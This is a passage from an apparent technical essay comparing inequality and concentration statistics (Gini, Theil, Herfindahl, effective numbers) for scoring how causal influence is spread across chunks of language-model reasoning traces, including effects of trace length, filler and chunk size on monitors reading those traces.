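Hurley and Rickard checked fifteen measures against every axiom in the table except symmetry, which all fifteen satisfy. They proved each pass, and for most failures they gave a short list of numbers on which the measure violates the axiom. Only the Gini coefficient satisfied all six axioms they checked.

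The Hoyer measure came closest. Its formula is

$$\frac{\sqrt{N} - \sum_i c_i \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}{\sqrt{N} - 1},$$

and it fails only cloning, by an amount that shrinks as the list gets longer. Hurley and Rickard admit that cloning is "an arguable criterion for certain applications", and they regard the Hoyer and Gini measures as equally good when the number of scores is fixed.

The $\ell^2/\ell^1$ ratio is the square root of the sum of squares divided by the sum. Their table lists it as failing cloning, babies and rising tide. It does fail the first two, but the rising tide entry is wrong. When their test list changes from 1, 3, 5 to 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, the ratio falls from 0.657 to 0.637, as rising tide requires. Dalton's footnote shows that it must fall, because the ratio obeys both the transfer principle and scale invariance.

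Kurtosis, which Hurley and Rickard define as $\sum c_i^4 / (\sum c_i^2)^2$, does worse, failing the transfer principle, cloning and babies. With scores of 0.3, 1 and 2, moving 0.01 from the middle chunk to the weakest should lower concentration, but kurtosis rises slightly, from 0.656 to 0.659. When Hurley and Rickard gradually replaced the ones in a list with zeros, kurtosis hardly changed until nearly all the list was zero, then rose sharply.

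For attention heads, Bogdan and colleagues use the more familiar version of kurtosis, which subtracts the mean and includes a factor of $N$. This version passes cloning but still fails the transfer principle. Moving one unit from the strongest score to the second-weakest in the list 0, 1, 3, 5 raises it from 1.57 to 1.85. It fails because it stays the same both when every score doubles and when every score gains a constant. Any scale-invariant statistic that obeyed the transfer principle would have to decrease when every score gains a constant.

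Hurley and Rickard report that two measures based on Shannon entropy fail all six tests, and that a third, Gaussian entropy, passes only the transfer principle and rising tide. These results are of little use for judging the entropy of influence shares. The main Shannon measure in their list uses squared scores, and they didn't flip its sign, so it tends to be high when the scores are even. Their table also marks it as failing scale invariance, but the formula they print divides by the total, so it can't depend on scale.

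The entropy $H$ of the influence shares can be turned into a concentration statistic in three ways, which meet different criteria. Its negative, $-H$, fails the cloning and babies criteria. One minus the normalised entropy, $1 - H/\ln N$, fails only cloning. The difference $\ln N - H$, which the economist Henri Theil introduced as an inequality index, meets all the criteria. In the table below, the verdicts for the Gini coefficient, the Hoyer measure and Hurley and Rickard's kurtosis come from their paper, the verdict for $\ell^2/\ell^1$ is a correction of theirs, and the rest are derived from the formulas.

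| Statistic | Transfer | Scale | Rising tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theil index, $\ln N - H$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coefficient of variation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hoyer measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One minus normalised entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
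| $\ell^2/\ell^1$ ratio | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kurtosis, $\sum c_i^4/(\sum c_i^2)^2$ | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Top-*k* share | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Top-*p*% share, read off the Lorenz curve | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A few of the passes have a small exception: a statistic that has already reached its maximum can't rise any further.

Of the fifteen measures that Hurley and Rickard compared, only the Gini coefficient satisfies every axiom, but the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, does too. Cowell notes that it obeys the same four basic axioms, and the remaining three follow. Dalton ranked the two measures joint first in 1920, slightly preferring Gini's because the Lorenz curve makes it easy to draw. The $\ell^2/\ell^1$ ratio also satisfies every axiom once it is multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, which turns it into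 a function of the coefficient of variation.

A later example comes from Dniestrzański (2015), in *Gini Index and Angle Measure as Special Cases of a Wider Family*. Treat the scores as an arrow in $N$-dimensional space and measure its angle from the arrow whose scores are all equal. The squared sine of that angle is

$$A = 1 - \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i c_i^2}.$$

This statistic is also a function of the coefficient of variation, so it satisfies all the axioms. It equals one minus the effective-sample-size ratio in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping*. For Chang's six scores, it is 0.47.

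Further axioms can narrow the choice to one statistic, but which one depends on the axioms. Dniestrzański describes a proof by Plata-Pérez and colleagues that only the Gini coefficient meets four conditions. Two of these are symmetry and scale invariance. The third fixes the value at $k/N$ when $k$ chunks have no influence and the rest share it equally. The fourth requires that when two lists have the same total and rank the chunks in the same order, the coefficient of their weighted average equals the same weighted average of their coefficients. This last condition is mathematically convenient, but it's hard to see why a reader of reasoning traces would insist on it.

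Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, wanted something else. If an analyst divides a population into groups, total inequality should equal a weighted sum of the inequality within each group plus a term for the differences between their averages. Among scale-invariant measures, only one family has this property. It includes Theil's indices and the square of the coefficient of variation, but not the Gini coefficient. In Cowell's notation, with $\mu$ for the mean score, the family is

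$$I_\theta = \frac{1}{\theta^2 - \theta}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{c_i}{\mu}\right)^{\theta} - 1\right].$$

The index is sensitive to transfers among the strongest chunks when $\theta$ is large and among the weakest when $\theta$ is negative. At $\theta = 2$ it is half the squared coefficient of variation, and as $\theta$ approaches 1 it becomes $\ln N - H$. For traces, $\theta$ has to be positive, because a single chunk with a score of zero makes the index infinite when $\theta$ is zero or negative.

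Decomposition would help anyone who wants to know whether influence is concentrated within a trace's planning sentences, within its calculations, or in one group more than the other. The Gini coefficient can mislead here because adding the same chunk to two traces with equal coefficients can raise one and lower the other. Dniestrzański gives two lists, 1, 4, 5 and 2, 2, 6, that both have a Gini coefficient of 0.267. If these are the chunk scores of two traces, adding a chunk with a score of 2 to each raises the first coefficient to 0.292 and lowers the second to 0.250.

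### When Lorenz curves do not cross

These statistics often rank traces the same way. If one trace's Lorenz curve lies below another's at some point and never above it, every statistic that obeys the four basic axioms ranks the trace with the lower curve as more concentrated. Economists say that the higher curve Lorenz-dominates the lower one.

The proof uses each axiom in turn. If one trace has 100 chunks and the other 150, three copies of the first contain 300 chunks in total, as do two copies of the second, and cloning doesn't change the statistic. Scale invariance lets the analyst rescale both lists to the same total, and symmetry lets the analyst sort both from weakest to strongest. A theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, which *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies* (Foster, Majumdar and Mitra, 1990) applies to incomes, then shows that averaging can turn the list with the lower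 curve into the list with the higher one. This averaging is equivalent to a series of transfers from stronger chunks to weaker ones, and each transfer lowers the statistic.

Anthony Atkinson proved in 1970 that, for a fixed total income, one Lorenz curve dominates another exactly when its distribution ranks higher under every welfare function that adds up individual utilities, where utility rises with income at a diminishing rate. Aaberge et al. (2017) credit his paper with starting the modern study of inequality measurement, and note that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969. Cowell gives an example using household incomes in the United States. The Lorenz curve for 2004 lies below the one for 1974, and all seven inequality indices he computes are higher in 2004, including the Gini coefficient, which rises from 0.395 to 0.466.

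When the curves cross, sound statistics can disagree. Suppose one chunk in a ten-chunk trace holds half the influence and the other nine share the rest equally. In a second trace, five chunks share all the influence equally and five have none.

| Statistic | One dominant chunk | Five equal chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Theil index | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.33 | 1.00 |
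| Top-1 share | 50% | 20% |
| Top-5 share | 72% | 100% |

The second trace is more concentrated by the Gini coefficient and the Theil index, but the first is more concentrated by the coefficient of variation, which depends more on the largest scores. Neither ranking is wrong, because the first trace is better for someone with time to read one chunk and the second for someone with time to read five.

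This also accounts for the puzzling pair of results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Chang's figures are medians, so they don't describe any particular trace. But if two traces had the two problem sets' median values, their Lorenz curves would have to cross. The trace with less influence in its top 5% would have the slightly higher Gini coefficient, so it would have to be more unequal further down. No formula can rank such traces unambiguously, so it makes sense to plot the curves before arguing about the statistics.

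### What fraction of the trace, or how many chunks?

Economists who study competition between firms use a different idea of concentration. They consider a market with two equal firms more concentrated than one with a hundred equal firms, although both have a Gini coefficient of zero. In 1977, Leslie Hannah and John Kay set out seven criteria for measures of market concentration. Latreille and Mackley turn these into exercises for students in *Using Excel to Illustrate Hannah and Kay's Concentration Axioms*. One of the seven is the transfer principle. Another requires concentration to rise when firms merge, and a third requires it to fall when a new firm enters with a below-average market share.

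The entry criterion conflicts with the inequality axioms. In one exercise, four firms have sales of 4,000, 3,000, 2,500 and 500. A newcomer then takes 5% of each firm's sales, which gives it 500 and leaves the others with 3,800, 2,850, 2,375 and 475. The Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares, falls from 0.315 to 0.287, as the criterion requires. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.275 to 0.360, because the market has gained another small firm. The Herfindahl index suits regulators better because they worry about how few competitors there are.

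Latreille and Mackley call a measure such as the Herfindahl index absolute because it depends on both the number of firms and how unequal they are. Relative measures such as the Gini coefficient depend only on inequality. The simplest way to tell the two kinds apart is to duplicate every firm in the list, which leaves a relative measure unchanged but halves the Herfindahl index.

Ecologists have a similar preference when they measure species diversity. Species correspond to chunks, and their abundances to influence. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that an entropy is not itself a diversity and that researchers should convert it to an effective number of species. If a forest has sixteen equally common species and loses eight, its Shannon entropy falls by only a quarter, from 2.77 to 2.08, while the effective number falls from 16 to 8. Lefcheck (2012), in *Diversity as effective numbers*,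 describes the reverse as the doubling property. If two communities have the same number of equally common species and share no species, combining them should double the diversity.

The general formula for effective numbers, which the ecologist Mark Hill proposed in 1973, is

$$D_q = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

The form of Hannah and Kay's index that economists call "numbers-equivalent" has the same formula. Setting $q = 2$ gives $1/\sum p_i^2$, the inverse of the Herfindahl index, and letting $q$ approach 1 gives $e^H$. Adding a chunk with no influence leaves both unchanged.

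A relative statistic measures what fraction of a trace's text matters, while an absolute one measures how many chunks matter. Suppose one trace has 100 chunks and another has 1,000, and in each a tenth of the chunks share all the influence equally. Both traces have a Gini coefficient of 0.9, but their effective numbers are 10 and 100. Someone with time to read 20 chunks could cover all the influence in the first trace but only a fifth of it in the second. The two traces would be equivalent to a company that pays for monitoring by the token and wants to know what proportion of its bill it could save.

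*The Herfindahl Index in Theory and Practice* objects to choosing a measure of market concentration from its mathematical properties alone. On this view, a measure earns its place by capturing the features of a market that affect competition. The objection is sound for traces too, because no axiom can establish whether a monitor is short of time or trying to save a percentage. Fortunately, the choice isn't final. Writing $T$ for the Theil index and $V$ for the coefficient of variation,

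$$D_1 = N e^{-T} \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_2 = \frac{N}{1 + V^2}.$$

Anyone who knows the number of chunks can therefore convert one kind of answer into the other. If a paper reports an average Gini coefficient but not the lengths of its traces, readers can't estimate even roughly how many chunks someone would have to read.

### Which axioms suit a trace?

The axioms come from work on incomes and signals, and some fit reasoning traces better than others. All of them assume nonnegative scores, so they apply only after the analyst has decided how to handle negative ones.

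Scale invariance makes it easier to compare methods that use different units, but it also allows a high Gini coefficient in a trace where no part has much influence. Dalton objected to scale invariance because he thought amounts should count as well as proportions, and his objection has some force here. Reporting the average absolute score alongside the concentration statistic shows when overall influence is low, so the statistic can remain scale-invariant.

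Rising tide depends on a meaningful zero. Cowell mentions a rival axiom, translation independence, under which adding one dollar to every income leaves inequality unchanged. The variance satisfies this axiom, so it might suit scores with an uncertain zero, such as Chang's, but it changes with the units of measurement. It is better to fix the zero point of the scores than to choose a statistic that doesn't need one.

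A statistic that obeys the Bill Gates axiom can be misleading when scores contain errors. If the correction for zero counts in Bogdan and colleagues' method leaves one chunk with an enormous score, the statistic will make the trace look highly concentrated because of one bad estimate.

Hurley and Rickard call cloning "somewhat controversial". They defend it by imagining scores drawn at random from a fixed distribution, where a good measure should converge as the sample grows. But a trace isn't a random sample, and no model produces clones in the strict sense. If a model wrote the same argument twice, deleting either copy might change nothing, because the other would still support the answer, so both copies could score close to zero. Cloning is best treated as a rule for comparing traces of different lengths, and it is the right rule only for someone who cares about fractions.

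Even the transfer principle has exceptions. A monitor that always reads exactly ten chunks is unaffected when influence moves between two chunks it won't read. The top-10 share is the relevant statistic for that monitor, even though it violates the transfer principle. It's a poor guide for anyone who might read nine or eleven chunks.

Symmetry, which requires a statistic to ignore who receives which income, is the hardest axiom to carry over from economics. It is reasonable for incomes because people have an equal claim to consideration. That reason doesn't apply to chunks, and their order is part of the reasoning. In Bogdan and colleagues' base-16 example, the change of plan at sentence 13 makes little sense to someone who hasn't read the failed attempt before it.

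Suppose the seven most influential sentences in a trace of 144 form a single paragraph, while in another trace with the same scores they lie about twenty sentences apart. Every symmetric statistic has the same value for both traces, but the second takes longer to check because a reader needs some of the text around each sentence to understand it. Position also matters when a monitor has to stop an agent before it acts, because influential sentences near the start of the trace are then more useful than those near the end.

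It is still simpler to keep the concentration statistic symmetric and to report separately where the most influential chunks lie and how many separate passages they form. A statistic that mixed unevenness with position could give two traces the same value for unrelated reasons. The Lorenz curve discards order, so it could no longer determine which of any two traces scored higher.

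## Changing the length of the trace

Reasoning traces vary widely in length, even for one model on one kind of problem. In Chang's run of 500 MATH problems, the median trace had 2,694 tokens, or about 168 chunks, and a quarter of the traces had more than 3,068 tokens. Comparing concentration across such traces requires knowing how the statistic changes with length alone.

The two simplest ways to lengthen a trace are cloning and padding. Cloning repeats the whole list of scores, so the numbers of strong and weak chunks rise in proportion. Padding adds only chunks with no influence. The table shows both applied to the six scores from Chang's polynomial example.

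| Statistic | Six scores | Cloned ten times | Six zeros added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.748 |
| Gini coefficient × $N/(N-1)$ | 0.595 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
| Theil index | 0.440 | 0.440 | 1.133 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| Hoyer measure | 0.458 | 0.311 | 0.681 |
| Normalised entropy (high means even) | 0.754 | 0.892 | 0.544 |
| Top-1 share | 43.7% | 4.4% | 43.7% |
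| Top-5% share, rounded up to whole chunks | 43.7% | 13.1% | 43.7% |
| Top-5% share, read off the Lorenz curve | 13.1% | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.313 | 0.031 | 0.313 |
| Effective number, $e^H$ | 3.86 | 38.6 | 3.86 |

### Repeating the same scores

Suppose we replace a trace of $N$ chunks with $r$ copies of itself. Each influence share $p_i$ becomes $r$ shares of $p_i/r$. These equal shares are adjacent when sorted, so the Lorenz curve doesn't change, and neither does the Gini coefficient.

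The Herfindahl index, $\sum p_i^2$, and the top-1 share both fall to $1/r$ of their old values. With ten copies, the top-2 share falls from 75.7% to 8.7%, slightly less than tenfold, because the top two chunks are now both copies of the strongest one.

The entropy rises by $\ln r$, since

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} r\cdot\frac{p_i}{r}\ln\frac{p_i}{r} = H + \ln r.$$

Its maximum also rises by $\ln r$, so the normalised entropy becomes

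$$\frac{H+\ln r}{\ln N+\ln r} = 1-\frac{T}{\ln (rN)},$$

where $T = \ln N - H$ is the Theil index. Cloning doesn't change $T$, but the logarithm below it keeps growing. Normalised entropy therefore creeps towards 1, the value for perfectly even influence, although the relative differences between chunks are the same as before. The word "normalised" suggests that dividing by $\ln N$ has removed the effect of length, and it hasn't.

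This affects the entropy curves in *Local Causal Attribution*, which track how many earlier passages each later passage depends on. The number of earlier passages grows along the trace. If half of them always shared all the influence equally, normalised entropy would be 0.70 for a passage with 10 before it and 0.85 for one with 100. The growing number of earlier passages could therefore explain the slow rise in many of those curves by itself, and a flat curve would mean that a shrinking fraction of the earlier passages matters.

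The top-5% share should not change under cloning, because it covers a fixed fraction of the trace. In the table it falls from 43.7% to 13.1% because 5% of six chunks is rounded up to one chunk, which is 17% of the trace, while 5% of 60 chunks is exactly three.

Rounding up also makes the statistic jump as a trace grows. If every chunk has equal influence, the top-5% share of a 20-chunk trace is 5%. At 21 chunks, the top group includes a second chunk and the share rises to 9.5%. It then falls gradually to 5% at 40 chunks and jumps again at 41. In a trace of 168 chunks the error is small, since the top nine chunks are 5.4% of the trace.

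Rounding may therefore partly explain why Chang's median top-5% share for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was higher on 24 problems than on 500. If Chang rounds up, short traces in the smaller set would inflate its median. Chang mentions a "short-trace edge case" in another test on the 24 traces, so at least one of them is short.

### Adding filler

Now add $m$ chunks with a score of zero. They come first in the sorted list, so the Lorenz curve starts with a flat stretch that covers a fraction $m/(N+m)$ of the horizontal axis. The old curve follows, squeezed into the remaining $N/(N+m)$. Its height hasn't changed, so the area under it shrinks by the same factor. The old area was $(1-G)/2$, which gives

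$$G' = 1-\frac{N}{N+m}\,(1-G).$$

If filler doubles the length of a trace with a Gini coefficient of 0.55, the coefficient rises to 0.775, although no influential chunk has changed. If all the original chunks had equal influence, the new coefficient would equal the fraction of the trace that is filler.

The formula can also be used to find the Gini coefficient of only the chunks that have influence. If a trace has a coefficient of 0.586, Chang's median for the 500 problems, and half of its chunks have no influence, the coefficient for the other half would be only 0.17. Influence would be spread fairly evenly across that half, so the 0.586 would not mean that a few steps were decisive.

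Padding the trace with zero scores changes neither the entropy nor the Herfindahl index, since zero shares add nothing to either sum, and the effective number stays at 3.86. But normalised entropy falls, because its divisor grows. Kurtosis can rise or fall. When calculated about the mean, it is 3.25 for four equal scores and one zero, and adding three more zeros lowers it to 1.

Adding filler to a trace raises every statistic that obeys the transfer principle, scale invariance and cloning, by the proof about added zeros. When traces differ in length, one number therefore can't measure both what fraction of a trace matters and how many chunks matter.

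A developer could raise a model's Gini coefficient by training it to write more filler. This wouldn't help someone who can read only twenty chunks, because those chunks would account for no more of the total influence than before.

Adding filler doesn't change the effective number, but cloning increases it, as in Lefcheck's doubling property. *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) uses the name "replication principle" for the general form, in which $m$ copies make diversity $m$ times as large. It reports that only Hill's effective numbers satisfy this principle within a broad class of measures based on averages.

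The Gini coefficient can also produce a count if the analyst knows $N$. Louail and Barthelemy (2017), in *Headphones on the wire*, used it to count the musical genres that dominate a person's listening. They found that when $D$ of $N$ numbers are equal and much larger than the rest, the Gini coefficient approaches $(N-D)/N$. Solving for $D$ gives $N(1-G)$, which they round down. By this count, most listeners had two or three dominant genres. For Chang's six scores, the count before rounding is 3.03. Padding leaves it unchanged, as the formula for $G'$ shows, but replacing each score with ten copies raises it to 30.3.

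### Short traces tend to look more even

Louail and Barthelemy divide the Gini coefficient by its maximum, $(N-1)/N$, so that lists of different lengths share a scale from 0 to 1. For Chang's six scores, this raises the coefficient from 0.496 to 0.595.

Statisticians use the same factor, $N/(N-1)$, for another reason. The ordinary Gini coefficient averages the gap between scores over all $N^2$ pairs, including the $N$ pairs that match a chunk with itself and have a gap of zero. Those pairs lower the average, especially in short lists. Leaving them out multiplies the coefficient by $N/(N-1)$.

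In *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, Deltas (2003) showed that the ordinary coefficient is too low in small populations for three common income distributions, and argued that the problem is much more general. This bias had often led economists to misread trends in industry concentration. In an example with shipping cartels, Deltas used the adjusted coefficient, controlled for market characteristics, and found that larger cartels had the same distribution of relative firm sizes as smaller ones.

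The adjustment doesn't always remove the whole bias. *A Scalable Formula for the Moments of a Family of Self-Normalized Statistics* (de la Peña, Yao and Zou, 2025) confirms that it does for gamma distributions, which include the exponential. If chunk scores were independent draws from an exponential distribution, whose true Gini coefficient is 0.5, the ordinary coefficient would average 0.417 in traces of six chunks and 0.497 in traces of 168. For Pareto distributions, in which very large values are much more common, even the adjusted coefficient is too low on average, especially in small samples.

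Unfortunately, the adjusted coefficient changes under cloning. It falls from 0.595 for the six scores to 0.504 for ten copies of them. The ordinary coefficient stays constant when a trace repeats its scores exactly, but it tends to rise when new chunks are fresh draws from one distribution, and the adjustment largely corrects that rise.

Whether to correct for small-sample bias depends on whether the trace is treated as a sample. A description of one finished trace needs no correction, because the trace's scores are the whole population. An analyst who wants to show that a model reasons differently on easy problems, where its traces are short, has to rule out the small-sample effect. The correction is only approximate even in that case, because chunk scores aren't independent draws. It makes little difference at 168 chunks, where it raises 0.586 to 0.590.

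Top shares can have a worse problem. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated samples from a Pareto distribution with a very heavy tail, similar to some estimates for wealth. In that distribution, the top 1% hold 65.8% of the total. The measured share averaged 40.5% in samples of 1,000 and still only 60.7% in samples of 100 million, because small samples usually miss the rare, enormous values that hold much of the total. A researcher who saw the top share grow with the sample could wrongly conclude that inequality had increased.

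If influence scores had such a tail, longer traces would have higher top shares even if the model produced every chunk in the same way. This bias is probably small for Chang's method, which clips extreme effects. It could be larger for Bogdan and colleagues' scores, where a rare answer can produce a huge divergence. Taleb and Douady add that the bias is weaker for groups broader than the top 1%, and that it is weak when the tail is only moderately heavy.

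They also prove that the top share of a pooled data set is at least as high as the average of its parts' top shares, weighted by each part's total. For example, two traces might have 20 chunks each, so that the top 5% of each is a single chunk. In the first trace, the scores total 40 and the two strongest chunks score 10 and 8. In the second, the scores total 8 and the strongest chunk scores 2. The top-5% share is 25% in both. When the traces are pooled, the top 5% is the two strongest chunks of the first trace, which hold 18 of the 48 points, or 37.5%. For the same reason, cutting a long trace into sections and averaging their top shares makes it look less concentrated than measuring it whole.

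### How much of a long trace is filler?

Several recent studies cut traces short and check whether the model can already answer. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this with six models on mathematics, science and programming problems. They stopped each trace at many points, including before its first word, and had the model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the earliest point at which accuracy was highest. The figure ranged from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B.

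Filler on this scale would largely determine a trace's Gini coefficient. If 64.3% of a trace had no influence and the rest mattered equally, the coefficient would be 0.643, higher than any of Chang's medians. If the useful part of every trace had a coefficient of 0.3, the difference in filler rates alone would put GPT-OSS-20B at 0.59 and Qwen3-30B at 0.82. Filler rates differed by 20 percentage points on average even between two traces by the same model on the same question.

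But text after the accuracy peak can still influence the answer. On MATH problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak and accuracy then fell by only 1.8 points, so most of that text may be close to padding. On graduate-level science questions, 61.4% came after the peak and accuracy fell by 17.0 points. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If the rest is real, later reasoning sometimes leads the model to abandon a correct answer, and that text would be useful to a monitor looking for errors.

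In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens in five models came after the model had reached its final answer, right or wrong. Removing these tokens safely is harder than finding them afterwards. Their method, which stops when steps become repetitive and the answer is stable, cut total tokens by 26.2% without losing accuracy. A simpler rule, which stops when consecutive trial answers agree, cut 82% of the tokens from one 7-billion-parameter model, but the model's accuracy fell from 58% to 35%.

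Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, divided 1,880 correct traces from four models on school and competition mathematics into steps. For each trace they found the critical prefix, the shortest opening part from which the model gives the correct answer when forced to stop. Between 61% and 93% of the steps came after it, depending on the model and the problem set. The median critical prefix was a single step in six of the eight combinations of model and problem set. On the hardest competition problems, 46% to 85% of the steps were still unnecessary by this test.

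However, a one-step critical prefix doesn't show that the first step was needed. One step is the shortest prefix in the study, so a problem that the model could answer without reasoning gets the same result. Min and colleagues' data suggest that such problems are common. When they prompted Qwen3-30B-Thinking to skip its reasoning, it solved 91.8% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 94.4% normally, though it still wrote about half as many tokens as usual.

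When Zhai and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini reading the prefixes, it could do without 31% to 60% of the steps. The gap between the original model and GPT-4o-mini was widest for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on competition mathematics, where Qwen3 could do without 90.9% of the steps and GPT-4o-mini only 31.0%. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at reading its own style. It may instead be better at mathematics than GPT-4o-mini and able to finish the solution unaided. In either case, text that the model no longer needs may still help a monitor follow the argument.

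They also claim to prove that training which rewards only correct answers makes endless reasoning optimal. In their model, a problem requires a fixed number of successful advances, each attempt succeeds with some probability, and steps carry no penalty. Their theorem is that no policy with a finite average length is optimal. But a policy that keeps trying until it has made enough advances and then stops always succeeds, and its average length is finite. The proof itself relies on a policy that can detect when it has made enough advances. The model shows only that such a reward does not discourage filler.

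Extra length can also be a sign that the reasoning is going wrong. Zhai and colleagues found that 44% of the longest tenth of DeepSeek-R1's answers to the competition problems were correct, compared with 93% at the best length. For Qwen3, 84% of the longest tenth were still correct. *Know When to Stop* (2026) finds that incorrect traces from a 4-billion-parameter model contain more unproductive self-reflection than correct ones of similar length. Such passages may help a monitor detect a problem even if they have little influence on the answer.

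These studies test whether the model needs the end of a trace, which is different from giving each chunk a score of zero. *SLAT* (2026) gives examples of filler in which a model repeats the problem statement at length or adds a formulaic check in pseudo-Python after a correct answer. By that description, much of Chang's polynomial example is also filler, yet two of its six chunks have more than three quarters of the influence.

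Repetition can even change the scores of the original steps, since two copies of the same argument may both score zero. Suppose four steps have scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the model then repeats the first step. The scores could become 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The Gini coefficient would rise from 0.25 to 0.40, the top-1 share would fall from 50% to 33%, and a shortlist of the highest-scoring steps would omit the most important one.

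## Changing how the trace is cut into pieces

An analyst can cut the same text into more or fewer chunks. The simplest such change is to merge neighbouring chunks. Suppose for now that all scores are positive and that a merged chunk's score is the sum of the original chunks' scores.

| Scores | After merging | Gini before | Gini after | Herfindahl before | Herfindahl after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
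| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2, 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.625 |

In the top row, each merger joins a strong chunk to a weak one, which evens out the scores. In the middle row, merging three of the four equal chunks makes the scores unequal only because of how the trace is cut. In the bottom row, each merger joins two equal chunks, so the relative sizes stay the same.

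The Herfindahl index is easier to predict. If the merged chunks have influence shares $a$ and $b$, it changes by

$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab.$$

Competition authorities use this rule for company mergers. In an example from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a firm with 20% of a market merges with one that has 5%, which raises the index by 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 points on the percentage scale that regulators use. Merging two chunks can't lower the index, and leaves it unchanged only if one of them has no influence.

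Merging adjacent chunks can raise or lower the Gini coefficient, even within one short trace. In Chang's polynomial example, merging chunks 2 and 3 lowers it from 0.496 to 0.397, while merging chunks 4 and 5 raises it to 0.504. The cut between chunks 4 and 5 splits the sentence "We need to find the number of distinct possible values of c", which dividing the trace by sentence would have kept whole.

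### From single tokens to 16-token chunks

Shen and colleagues report that about 8% of the small model's tokens account for the salient disagreement with the larger model. If 8% of a trace's tokens shared all the influence equally and the other 92% had none, the Gini coefficient over tokens would be 0.92.

Now cut the trace every 16 tokens. If the influential tokens are scattered at random, a chunk contains none of them with probability $0.92^{16} = 0.263$, so about 74% of the chunks contain at least one. The full distribution is binomial:

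| Influential tokens in the chunk | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chunks | 26.3% | 36.6% | 23.9% | 9.7% | 3.4% |

The average is 16 × 0.08 = 1.28 influential tokens per chunk. Writing $F(k)$ for the fraction of chunks with at most $k$ of them, the Gini coefficient over chunks in a long trace is

$$G = \frac{1}{1.28}\sum_{k \ge 0} F(k)\bigl(1-F(k)\bigr) = \frac{0.582}{1.28} \approx 0.45.$$

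The coefficient has halved, although no token's influence has changed. Cutting the trace every 8 tokens would give 0.60, and cutting it every 29 tokens, the average sentence length in the *Thought Anchors* traces, would give 0.35.

These figures depend on influential tokens being scattered at random. The tokens may instead come in runs, for instance when a whole phrase states the plan. The table below keeps the 8% and the 16-token chunks, and assumes that runs occur at random but never cross a chunk boundary.

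| Length of each run | Chunks with any influence | Gini over chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 74% | 0.45 |
| 2 tokens | 49% | 0.60 |
| 4 tokens | 28% | 0.74 |
| 8 tokens | 15% | 0.85 |
| 16 tokens | 8% | 0.92 |

At the other extreme, if the influential tokens were spaced as evenly as possible, with one or two in every chunk, the coefficient would be 0.16. A token-level value of 0.92 is therefore compatible with any chunk-level value from 0.16 to 0.92, depending on where the influential tokens are.

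Clustering on a larger scale also matters, since the strongest disagreements in Shen and colleagues' data mostly come early in the text. If 24% of the tokens in the first fifth of a trace and 4% of the rest were influential, the overall rate would still be 8%, but the coefficient over 16-token chunks would be 0.63 instead of 0.45.

This explains how Shen and colleagues' token-level coefficient of 0.936 and Chang's chunk-level coefficient of about 0.55 could both be right. If the 6.4% of tokens that would produce 0.936 were scattered at random, the coefficient over 16-token chunks would be 0.50, at the bottom of Chang's range. If those tokens were slightly clustered, it would rise to 0.55. But the two studies measure different things, so this calculation doesn't prove that they agree.

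### The same problem on maps

Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. A statistic computed from districts can change with the size of the districts (the scale effect) or with the position of their borders (the zoning effect).

*Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?* (2019) discusses data in which 80% of addresses, 50% of street segments and 20% of grid squares had no crime. The Gini coefficient is never lower than the fraction of empty units, so it must have been at least 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. Other researchers had left out the empty places and concluded that crime was equally concentrated at all three scales. The paper rejects this conclusion because a place without crime is also evidence about where crime happens. Discarding chunks with zero influence before computing a Gini coefficient would be the same mistake.

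The choice of unit sometimes matters little. *Universal Model of Urban Street Networks* (2025) recomputes a spatial Gini coefficient on grids of different sizes and finds that changing the grid size shifts the coefficient about as much as random variation between simulated networks does. Showing this required trying several grids, and showing it for a reasoning trace would require trying several chunk lengths.

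Fixed-length chunks also have a zoning effect, because the first cut could come a few tokens earlier or later. Suppose a 16-token phrase holds half the influence in a trace, spread evenly over its tokens. If the phrase exactly fills a chunk, the top-1 share is at least 50%. If all the cuts move by eight tokens, the phrase is split between two chunks and adds 25% to each, so the top-1 share could fall to little more than 25%.

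### Sentences, paragraphs or a fixed number of tokens

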